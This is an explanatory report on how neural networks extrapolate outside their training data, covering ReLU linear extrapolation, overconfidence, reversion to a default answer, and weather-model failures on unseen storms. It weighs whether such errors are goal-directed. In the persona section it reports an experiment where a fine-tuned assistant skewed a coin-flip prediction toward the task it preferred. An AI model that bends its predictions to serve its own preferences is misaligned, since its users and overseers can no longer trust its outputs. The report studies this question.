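# How neural predictors err outside their training data, and whether those errors serve a goal

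## What does it mean for a prediction error to be nonsense, biased or goal-directed?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set them by running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters a little at a time until the outputs are close to the recorded answers. The finished network returns an output for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike any of the examples. On those inputs, the output is often wrong and sometimes absurd.

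AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm, are particularly interested in what kind of mistakes these are. Any mistake can do damage, but a thousand mistakes that push events the same way pose a different problem from a thousand with no common direction. One claim in the field is that when a network has learned only to predict, its errors on unfamiliar inputs are not directed at any outcome in the world, unless something selects for errors that are. Whether this claim holds depends partly on evidence and partly on the meaning of "biased", which statisticians and safety researchers use differently.

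### Predictors and their training data

A predictor here is a model that developers train only to match recorded outcomes or text. Its training doesn't reward it for the effects of its outputs. For example, a network that learns from old weather records to forecast tomorrow's temperature is a predictor. If developers instead rewarded the network whenever a reader clicked on its forecast, it would not be a predictor, because the consequences of its outputs would shape its parameters.

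Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are first trained to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this phase, called pre-training, in which the model is given the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

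Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong each output is. For a temperature forecast, it might be the squared difference between the forecast and the thermometer reading. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave that word a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.61. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss, using an enormous number of examples. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, a post by the pseudonymous author porby on the forum LessWrong, points out that a predictor typically faces a recorded right answer for every output. Each output can therefore be scored immediately, whereas a system that learns a game from wins and losses alone gets its score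 at the end of the match.

The examples come from somewhere, and the range and frequency of inputs in that source make up the training distribution. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens this assumption to a contract and shows what happens to the arithmetic when the contract fails. Call the training distribution P and the distribution that the model meets in use Q. Then:

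average loss on Q = average loss on P + (average loss on Q − average loss on P)

Training reduces the average loss on P. It does not directly reduce the term in brackets, which can be large even for a model with no training error, because perfect behaviour on the inputs that training covered need not constrain behaviour on other inputs.

Covariate shift is the clearest case of a mismatch between training data and the data a model meets in use ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it formally as a change in P(X) between training and use while P(Y | X) stays the same, where X is the input, Y is the correct output, and P(Y | X) is the rule that links them. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to judge the sentiment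 of posts on one social media platform and then has to judge posts on another. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both platforms, but the mix of posts differs. In concept shift, the rule itself changes. For example, the same article counts as local news for one newspaper and world news for another.

Covariate shift matters most here because it keeps errors clearly defined. An unfamiliar input still has a right answer, given by the same rule as before, but the model had no examples of such inputs to learn from.

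An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very unlikely under the training distribution or absent from it, and a model's output on such an input is an extrapolation. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that researchers use the term ambiguously, and that people may therefore mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish four kinds of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. OOD inputs also vary in how far they are from the training data. For a model trained on clear photographs, a photograph taken in light fog is close to the training data, while a square of television static is very far from it.

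A network's output may give no sign that the input was unfamiliar, because the network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. As *Exactness at Inference* (2026) puts it, the network "answers with the same fluency". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. Shown an airplane, it may confidently classify it as a cat or a dog, the only categories it has.

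### porby's claim

The clearest statement of the claim comes from porby, who guesses that for purely predictive models "differing generalization strategies will primarily imply differences in error, but not agentically biased error". A generalisation strategy is the rule a network has learned, including what it implies for inputs outside the training data. Two networks can fit the same examples equally well and still extend them differently. By "agentically biased", porby means what this report calls goal-directed bias, meaning errors that are skewed, across many inputs, toward bringing about some outcome in the world. So porby's guess is that two such networks will make different errors far from their data, without those errors serving a goal.

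This claim is a guess that porby made before running the experiments that would test it. A later *FAQ* on what porby calls "goal agnosticism" grants that a network could in principle express goals outside its training distribution. It argues only that predictive training is very unlikely to produce such a network, because nothing in the training rewards consistency outside that distribution. The *FAQ* expects that, by default, the output "devolves into ever more chaotic noise" with distance from the data.

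Nonsense here means an output that neither the right answer nor a goal explains. It may be random or the same every time, so "noise" is too narrow a word for it, because noise suggests errors without any pattern. If a cat-dog classifier labels every airplane a dog, its error is completely predictable, yet nobody would conclude that the classifier is working to increase the number of dogs.

### Three readings of "unbiased"

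Statisticians split error into two parts. Take a question whose true answer is 20 degrees, and suppose that five separately trained copies of a network answer 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22. Their mean is 18. The gap between that mean and the truth, −2, is the statistical bias across training runs: the part of the error that remains after averaging. The variance is the part that changes from one run to the next, measured as the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean, which comes to 8. The average squared error is 12, and the two parts account for all of it:

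average squared error = bias² + variance = 4 + 8 = 12

One can make the same split by averaging over repeated samples or over different questions, and the results may differ, so a claim about bias is incomplete without a description of what was averaged over.

A person who calls a network's errors unbiased might mean that they average to zero over a set of questions, that they vary between training runs so that no particular mistake recurs, or that they favour no outcome in the world. porby's claim is only about favouring outcomes. Errors can lean heavily to one side and recur in every training run without favouring any outcome.

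In an invented example, three forecasters predict the high temperature, in degrees Fahrenheit, for the same three winter days and three summer days. Their readers buy electricity in advance, and buy more when they expect severe cold (for heating) or severe heat (for air conditioning). The first forecaster errs at random. The second has a faulty thermometer and is always 8 degrees too low. The third wants readers to buy more electricity. The table gives each forecaster's error, which is the forecast minus the true temperature.

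| Day | True high | Random forecaster | Always-low forecaster | Power-selling forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, day 1 | 30 | +13 | −8 | −6 |
| Winter, day 2 | 25 | −4 | −8 | −10 |
| Winter, day 3 | 35 | −12 | −8 | −8 |
| Summer, day 1 | 88 | +11 | −8 | +9 |
| Summer, day 2 | 92 | −3 | −8 | +7 |
| Summer, day 3 | 95 | −5 | −8 | +8 |
| Average size of error | | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average error, with sign | | 0 | −8 | 0 |
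| Errors that raise power purchases | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The three forecasters have the same average size of error. Average signed error, the usual check for statistical bias, shows bias only in the always-low forecaster and does not distinguish the power-selling forecaster from the random one. Only the count in the last row shows that the power-selling forecaster's errors all lead readers to the same action, which is goal-directed bias.

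The always-low forecaster also shows that an error can repeat across training runs without serving a goal. If every thermometer in the country came from the same faulty batch, every forecaster trained on their readings would have the same 8-degree error. The error would be statistically systematic, but it wouldn't serve anyone's plan. Variation between runs doesn't rule out a goal either. Five training runs could produce five forecasters that each push readers toward a different purchase, and these biases might cancel out when averaged even though each forecaster's bias was goal-directed.

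Somebody always stands to gain from an error with a fixed sign, so a benefit alone doesn't show that the error is goal-directed. All six of the always-low forecaster's errors help to sell coats, because readers who expect cold weather buy them, but the faulty thermometer would go on reading low even if low readings began to hurt coat sales. The power-selling forecaster's errors change direction when the season changes, because selling more power then requires the opposite mistake. For errors to follow an outcome through changing circumstances, something has to connect them to it, whether a forecaster's intention, a reward for sales, or a customer who keeps only the forecasters that suit him.

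Six out of six is weak evidence by itself. Random errors would match an outcome named in advance once in 64 attempts, so an investigator who tried a hundred unrelated outcomes should expect one or two matches by luck. Tests on real networks need many more inputs and a good account of what the correct predictions would have been.

The distinction matters in practice because competence can make a failure worse. *2-D Robustness*, a forum post, proposes measuring how well a system holds up in new situations on two axes instead of one, roughly its capabilities and its alignment with the intended objective. In this view, a system that becomes totally confused in a new situation may be preferable to one that stays competent while pursuing the wrong objective. A confused system can still kill people if it controls something dangerous, but it does not look for ways around the people trying to correct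 it.

### The model and the character it predicts

Language models add a complication that weather forecasters do not, because much of the text they learn to predict is written by or about people who have goals. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. In the model's continuation, David had been quietly pursuing the same job, so he wrote her a lukewarm reference. The motive and the plan to act on it are David's. The model, which had no job at stake, produced a likely continuation of a story about an office rivalry.

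The same holds when the character is an AI assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language account of the idea, says that a chatbot's user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character", the Assistant, in a text that the model generates. porby gives the example of a predictor that, with the right prompt, could reproduce the moves of a very strong chess player and beat a human. One could usefully describe the simulated player as wanting to win, but the *FAQ* denies that the prompt turns the underlying model into a chess maximiser. The preference for winning positions disappears when the prompt is changed.

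Goal-directed text is not by itself evidence of goal-directed error. Error is the distance between a prediction and what would really have come next, so if a character is about to lie, a model that predicts the lie has made little error. For the model itself to show goal-directed bias, its predictions would have to deviate from the accurate ones in the same direction across stories, speakers and subjects that have no goal in common. Marks and colleagues compare such bias to an actor playing Hamlet who has the prince call for higher pay for actors. Hamlet's own ambitions are part of the play, but the speech about wages distorts the part to serve the actor.

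Distinguishing the model from the character it imitates does not make a predictor safe to use. porby says that a strong predictor set to predict only catastrophic sequences would cause a catastrophe, whether the goal belonged to the model or the character. The distinction matters for what the system does by default, when nobody has asked it to imitate someone dangerous.

How far the distinction holds in finished products is an open question, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model has its own alien agency and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model has no purposes of its own and is like an operating system on which characters run. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states, though they concede that no definition is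 well established.

The same paper also reports a small experiment that shows what bias in a model's predictions can look like. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide the model's task: a dice probability problem if heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water supply if tails. The prompt ends just before the result. An accurate predictor with no further information should treat the coin as fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, which paired five tasks it tends to prefer with five it tends to avoid and swapped the sides of the coin, it gave substantially more probability to the side that led to the preferred task. The base model typically stayed near 50%.

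Only the base model is strictly a predictor, and its errors on this test favoured no outcome. The assistant's developers had adjusted it toward responses they preferred. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model itself has acquired preferences or whether the Assistant's traits have affected text attributed to someone else. The favoured outcome is also modest, since it concerns only which task comes up next in a text, and 50 variants of a single prompt are little evidence of how either model behaves on other kinds of input.

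## What does a network compute far from its training data?

porby expected a predictor's output to become more and more chaotic as its inputs move away from the training data. In the networks that researchers have analysed most closely, the output becomes simpler. A basic network continues the trend it had at the edge of its data in a straight line, while a network that classifies photographs often drifts toward a single default answer. Which of these happens depends on the network's design, on the loss, and on whether the input is unusually large or just unusual.

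### Straight lines beyond the data

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds an adjustable constant and passes the total through an activation function. The constant is known as a bias term, which has nothing to do with biased errors. The best-understood activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

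ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Every unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so it computes one formula of the form Wx + b, which is a straight line for one input and a flat plane for two. When a unit switches, the formula changes. For example, a network with two units can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones, so its graph has two straight pieces that meet at zero. Larger networks have more pieces and can follow a curve closely, much as a polygon with many sides can follow a circle. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear.

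A finite number of units can produce only a finite number of pieces, so the last piece in each direction goes on forever. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks with many inputs. Each on-off pattern of the units holds in a convex region, where a straight line between any two points stays inside the region. A ray drawn outward from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray ends up in one that it never leaves, and from there on the output changes at a constant rate along the ray.

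That argument doesn't show how far out the last region begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions straighten out almost immediately. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. R², which is 1 when a line fits perfectly, was always above 0.99. They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. At distance t along a ray, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks roughly as 1/t.

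Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2, so the network continues along the line y = 2x − 1. It predicts about 9 instead of 25 at x = 5, and about 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. A real network would probably do slightly worse, because its last straight piece cuts across the curve and so is less steep than the curve is at x = 1. If the last corner is at x = 0.8, that piece has a slope of 1.8 and the network predicts about 8.2 at x = 5.

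More examples from the same range would not fix this. *Exactness at Inference* reports an experiment in which networks with twelve units learned x² between −3 and 3, with the number of examples rising from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of corners they used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the corners. Without examples outside the range, training did not place any corners there.

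These errors are systematic. Every network that continues x² in a straight line will eventually predict too little, because the true curve bends upward. If the curve bends downward, a straight line eventually predicts too much. For example, a network that learns the square root of x between 0 and 1 has a slope of about 0.5 at x = 1, so it predicts about 3 at x = 5, where the right answer is 2.24. The shape of the curve determines the sign of the error. Like the error of the forecaster with the faulty thermometer, it doesn't depend on anything the prediction might bring about.

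*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) supports this account with different mathematics. It shows that, for the networks it analyses, the output far from a set of reference points is exponentially close to a straight-line continuation from one dominant unit. This result does not depend on the training distribution at the new input.

### When the straight line is right

Some target functions are linear, and Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can learn these correctly at any distance from the training data if the training examples cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input variables to one sign during training, or held one constant, the errors outside the training range became much larger. They suggest that this helps to explain failures caused by misleading correlations in a dataset. For example, if every camel in a collection of photographs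 stands in a desert, the network has no examples in the direction "camel, but no desert".

A network can also extrapolate accurately on a function made of straight pieces, provided the training examples include all its corners. *Exactness at Inference* gives the absolute value |x| as a case where a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error. The same network could in principle represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that covered only three of them would contain no information about the other forty-seven.

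For most curves, the training examples don't determine the values outside their range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. Between −π and π the two are so close that noisy data may not distinguish them, but they diverge sharply beyond that range. When the noise is large enough, no test on data from the training range can show which one a network has learned. Telling them apart then requires other information, such as the network's design or an assumption about the problem.

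Under suitable assumptions, networks can extrapolate quite well. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives conditions under which extrapolation is stable, and shows how the distance a network can cover depends on the regularity of the target function. It also notes that trained networks in scientific applications often generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees imply. These findings qualify the earlier results but don't contradict them, because a network's predictions can stay close to a smooth target for some distance past the edge of the training data, even if they eventually diverge.

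How a network fails outside its training data depends on its activation function. The sigmoid function levels off in both directions, so a sigmoid network's output eventually does too. In one measurement in *Exactness at Inference*, a sigmoid network was trained on x² between −3 and 3, where the curve reaches 9 at each edge. Outside that range, its output kept rising and flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) also derives a constant limit for sigmoid and similar networks, and finds that the constant depends heavily on the training data. Its informal statement of the result places the levelling-off near the border of the training range, but the measured network levelled off clearly beyond it.

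GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, behaves more like ReLU. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other. A network fitted to x² normally contains some units that grow as x increases and others that grow as x decreases, so their sum grows on both sides. *Exactness at Inference* measured one such network, which returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. The correct value at both points is 40,000.

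### Why confidence can rise with distance

A classifier, such as a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters:

probability of the leading class = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

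If the scores are linear along a ray, the gap between them grows in proportion to distance. Suppose the gap is 0.5t at distance t. At t = 2, the gap is 1 and the network gives the leading class a probability of 0.73. At t = 20, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The probability rises only because the gap grows with distance, since there is no more evidence for that class at the second point than at the first.

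Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's probability for one class approaches 1 as the input grows in nearly every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays this effect. It divides all the scores by a fixed number before they are converted to probabilities. With a divisor of 10, the network in the example still reaches a probability of 0.99995 at t = 200.

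They also multiplied every pixel value in images of random noise by a factor, and measured how large the factor had to be before the network was 99.9% confident. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, because they had pixel values above the allowed maximum.

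Without this scaling, the networks were less confident on noise than on real images. The average probability of the leading class fell from 0.99 on real digits to 0.46 on noise for the digit network, but only from 0.95 to 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network. Both networks had ten classes, so a guess with no information would give each class a probability of 0.10.

Training can change this behaviour. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, with a loss that rewarded equal probabilities for all classes, the average confidence of the digit and CIFAR-10 networks on similar noise fell to 0.10. A stricter version of the method raised the median scaling factor for the digit network from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵. A large enough factor still produced high confidence, and avoiding that altogether takes a different design. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose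 units respond only near particular points, give almost equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from all of those points.

### Reversion to a default answer

For years, many researchers assumed that networks are generally overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, questioned this for networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images with thousands of pixel values. They observed that predictions often move toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant tends to be close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

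OCS = the value of f that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)

N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the recorded answer for example i, and L is the loss. The formula doesn't include the inputs. For squared error, the OCS is the average of the recorded answers. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, it is the frequency of each class. If a training set has 900 cats and 100 dogs, the OCS gives "cat" a probability of 90% for every image.

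Kang and colleagues tested the idea in nine comparisons across eight datasets, using ImageNet with two kinds of unfamiliar images.

| Training data | Less familiar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | The same kinds of object with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | Artistic renditions and, separately, sketches |
| OfficeHome, product images of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
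| BREEDS living-17, living things | Different subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26, objects | Different subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon, product reviews | Reviews by other users |
| SkinLesionPixels, medical skin images | Images from patients in other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |

The researchers trained classifiers with cross-entropy and reward-predicting networks with squared error. For numerical answers such as age, the networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and the loss (Gaussian negative log-likelihood) measured how improbable the recorded answer was under that prediction. The OCS for this last loss is the mean and standard deviation of all the training answers, which is a very uncertain prediction.

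The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is. It uses a separate simple model trained to tell the test set apart from the training data, and equals the average probability this model assigns to the correct source on the test set. A score of 0.5 means the model can't distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly.

They also measured how far the predictions were from the OCS. For squared error they used the average squared difference. For the other two losses they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. With ten equally common classes, a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a divergence of 1.80 from the OCS, while 28% for one class and 8% for each of the others has a divergence of 0.13.

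As the OOD score rose, the predictions moved closer to the OCS. The trend was fairly consistent across images and text, all three losses, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks that predicted a standard deviation predicted a larger one on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if predictions move toward the OCS. This ruled out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs merely make every output smaller.

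Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident, so this choice alone may have brought the predictions closer to the OCS. The OOD score also measures how easily a test set can be told apart from the training data, which isn't always how difficult it is. A test set containing only red cars from the training data would score high, although the network would probably handle it well. The distance measure allows a fair comparison only if the test sets have roughly the same mix of correct answers.

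### Why the default answer takes over

Kang and colleagues explain the pattern by following the input through the network. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called features, that represents the input, multiplies them by a weight matrix and adds bias terms. In a trained network, the matrix responds strongly to fairly few directions, and the features of familiar inputs mostly lie along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so the multiplication produces smaller values.

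The loss of signal compounds from layer to layer. In a hypothetical example, each layer passes on 90% of the signal from a familiar image but only 40% of the signal from an unfamiliar one. After five layers, 59% of the familiar image's signal is left, compared with 1% of the unfamiliar image's. The bias terms don't depend on the input, so they are the same for both images and determine almost the whole output for the unfamiliar one.

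The researchers checked each part of this explanation on networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of the features lay along the main directions of the next weight matrix, and the signal in the later layers shrank. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, so that the rest of the network ran on its bias terms alone, the output closely matched the OCS. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

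One possible reason the bias terms contain the OCS is the order in which networks learn. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks learn the average answer before they learn to distinguish between inputs. They proved this for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, under certain conditions on the data, and observed it in convolutional networks trained on images. Bias terms produce this effect because they can lower the loss on every example at once. Correlations between inputs can also produce it, but it disappeared in a linear network that had no bias terms and was trained on uncorrelated inputs.

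The bias terms may learn the average early in training but not keep it until the end. Kang and colleagues proved that when a simplified network with two classes and one bias term in the last layer finishes training, the bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It approximates the optimal constant solution (OCS) if those examples have the same mix of classes as the full training set, which they may not.

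Later work supports parts of the explanation. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes training as a series of corrections that spread from each example to similar inputs, and argues that out-of-distribution inputs receive only weak or ambiguous corrections. *BootOOD* (2025) separates familiar from unfamiliar images by the length of their feature vectors, which indirectly supports the claim that features shrink. Neither paper tests whether the output then approaches the OCS.

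### When predictions move away from the default

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce larger features. Kang and colleagues altered digits to make the network fail. These adversarial inputs had larger features than ordinary digits in every layer measured, and the predictions moved further from the OCS.

The other exception occurred without a deliberate attack, in networks that estimated age from photographs. Their predictions moved toward the OCS when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark specks over the image. The predicted age rose with the amount of noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Such a rule works on ordinary faces, and it would be enough to push all the errors in one direction even if the networks had no goal.

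The exceptions show that the output depends both on how unfamiliar an input is and on whether its unusual part resembles something the network responds to. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say when reversion to the OCS will occur or how far it will go.

### The loss determines the fallback

Reversion can make a network look cautious. Kang and colleagues gave networks the task of either classifying an image or abstaining. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. Each network learned to predict the reward for each option, and a simple rule then picked the option with the highest prediction. The network is still a predictor, because its training only compared its outputs with recorded rewards.

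With ten equally common classes, a fixed guess such as "truck" is right one time in ten. Its average reward is:

0.1 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The OCS therefore predicts −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so the rule selects abstaining. In tests on four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label for an image and their OCS therefore gives it zero probability. The two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the ordinary classifiers fell further behind as the images became less familiar.

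The caution comes entirely from the reward values that the developers chose. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.05, a fixed guess would earn 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055 on average, more than abstaining. A network that reverted to the OCS would then look reckless, because it would guess on the images least like its training data.

Developers can arrange for a network's default output far from its training data to be harmless, but they can also make it harmful by accident, for instance if the action with the best average reward in the training data is dangerous in unusual conditions. In both cases the default is the same whatever the situation, so it can't adjust to obstacles as pursuing an outcome would require.

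### Larger inputs and stranger inputs

Hein and colleagues find that confidence goes up away from the training data, while Kang and colleagues find that it goes down. The two results are compatible because the papers move away from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by larger and larger numbers. Kang and colleagues change what an image contains, for example by replacing a photograph with a sketch, while the pixel values stay in their normal range.

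A simplified formula shows how both can be right. Suppose that the bias terms favour neither of two classes, and that the gap between their scores is the size of the input multiplied by its overlap with the weights. A familiar image with size 1 and overlap 5 has a gap of 5, so the network is 99.3% confident. A strange image of the same size with an overlap of 0.05 has a gap of 0.05, and the confidence falls to 51%, close to the OCS of 50%. Even with this small overlap, the gap grows in proportion to the input's size, so making the strange image 100 times larger raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%.

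For images, the limit on pixel values usually keeps the size from growing very far, but a network may still not revert to its default answer within that limit. Hein and colleagues took their enlarged noise images and reduced every pixel value above the permitted maximum to that maximum. At the median enlargement factor for CIFAR-10, this leaves about seven in eight values at the maximum, which makes the image almost white with some darker specks. Depending on the dataset, the networks still gave a confidence above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. These images were valid inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the networks' answers to them were far from the defaults.

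The network's design also matters. Many modern networks, including most language models, contain layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed bound for every input. They also proved that, for a broad class of networks without this step, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

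Their proof also depends on how training works. They show that, in a network with layer normalisation, hand-chosen weights can fit the training data perfectly and still produce outputs of unlimited size. So the bound comes from the network's design together with gradual training from random weights.

The same paper helps explain why images behave differently from one-dimensional curves. The proof that outputs can explode assumes that the training inputs all point in broadly similar directions. With thousands of dimensions, most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles, so this condition rarely holds. *Exactness at Inference* similarly limits its claim about diverging outputs to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation.

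An output can also be bounded without being the OCS. The sigmoid network trained on x² between −3 and 3 levelled off at about 20 and 23, whereas the OCS for squared error would be 3, the average of x² over that range. A classifier's probabilities can never exceed 1, but those of the ReLU classifiers still went to the opposite extreme from the OCS. The guarantee for layer normalisation rules out enormous outputs but does not determine which moderate output the network will give.

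Whether a moderate output is better depends on the problem. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the network with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50 and the ordinary network, without it, had 0.31, although their scores on small proteins were nearly the same. The ordinary network made more extreme predictions, which were usually wrong on this task. But it does better on data that follow a straight line, because it continues the line correctly while the normalised network flattens out.

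An extreme output is easy to notice. If a model that normally predicts house prices between $200,000 and $800,000 returns $90 million, somebody will probably check the input. If it returns $450,000 because that is the average in its training data, the answer looks reasonable. For this reason, *Exactness at Inference* considers reversion to a constant the more dangerous failure.

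## How do large trained models fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Large models trained on real data can also give a moderate answer when the right answer is extreme. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can compare each forecast with what happened. Language models, video models and models of planetary orbits fail in other ways, and some of their wrong answers look much like right ones.

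### Storms that a weather model had never seen

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines decades of observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the network predicts the state six or twelve hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats the process to forecast several days ahead.

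Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how the AI weather model FourCastNet handles a storm stronger than any in its training data. They started with ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. A tropical cyclone's central air pressure falls as the storm strengthens, so they deleted every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, on a scale that ends at Category 5. They also prepared four other training sets for comparison. They trained FourCastNet five times on each set, from different random starting weights, and tested all 25 networks on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa.

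| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Followed the strengthening fairly well, but made the storms somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same as with everything |
| No strong storms anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many Pacific storms |
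| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many Atlantic storms |

The difference was large for Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Lee with each version, running its five trained networks from 51 slightly different starting states. Nearly all the forecasts from the networks trained with strong storms reached Category 5 strength. The networks trained without them all predicted that Lee would first weaken and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on those networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

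When a forecast began from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks also weakened it toward the range they had learned, although the real storm was still strengthening. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms forecast everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other networks did. Their forecasts for strong storms also looked normal.

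The reduced training set still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so low pressure alone did not make the tropical cyclones unfamiliar. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour, and the two kinds have different wind patterns. FourCastNet benefited from training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean but not from training on strong storms outside the tropics. A version trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 Pacific storms.

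Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on its whole pattern and on the training set. Hurricane Lee was far outside the training data of one version of FourCastNet and well inside that of another, although the two had the same design. A larger training set makes some unfamiliar inputs familiar, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will handle the rest.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts kept a basic physical balance found in real cyclones, where the inward push of the pressure difference roughly equals the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong storms, so the imbalance alone can't explain why only one version failed to predict Category 5 storms. The experiment covered one model and one kind of weather, and Sun and colleagues describe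 extending the results to other models as speculation.

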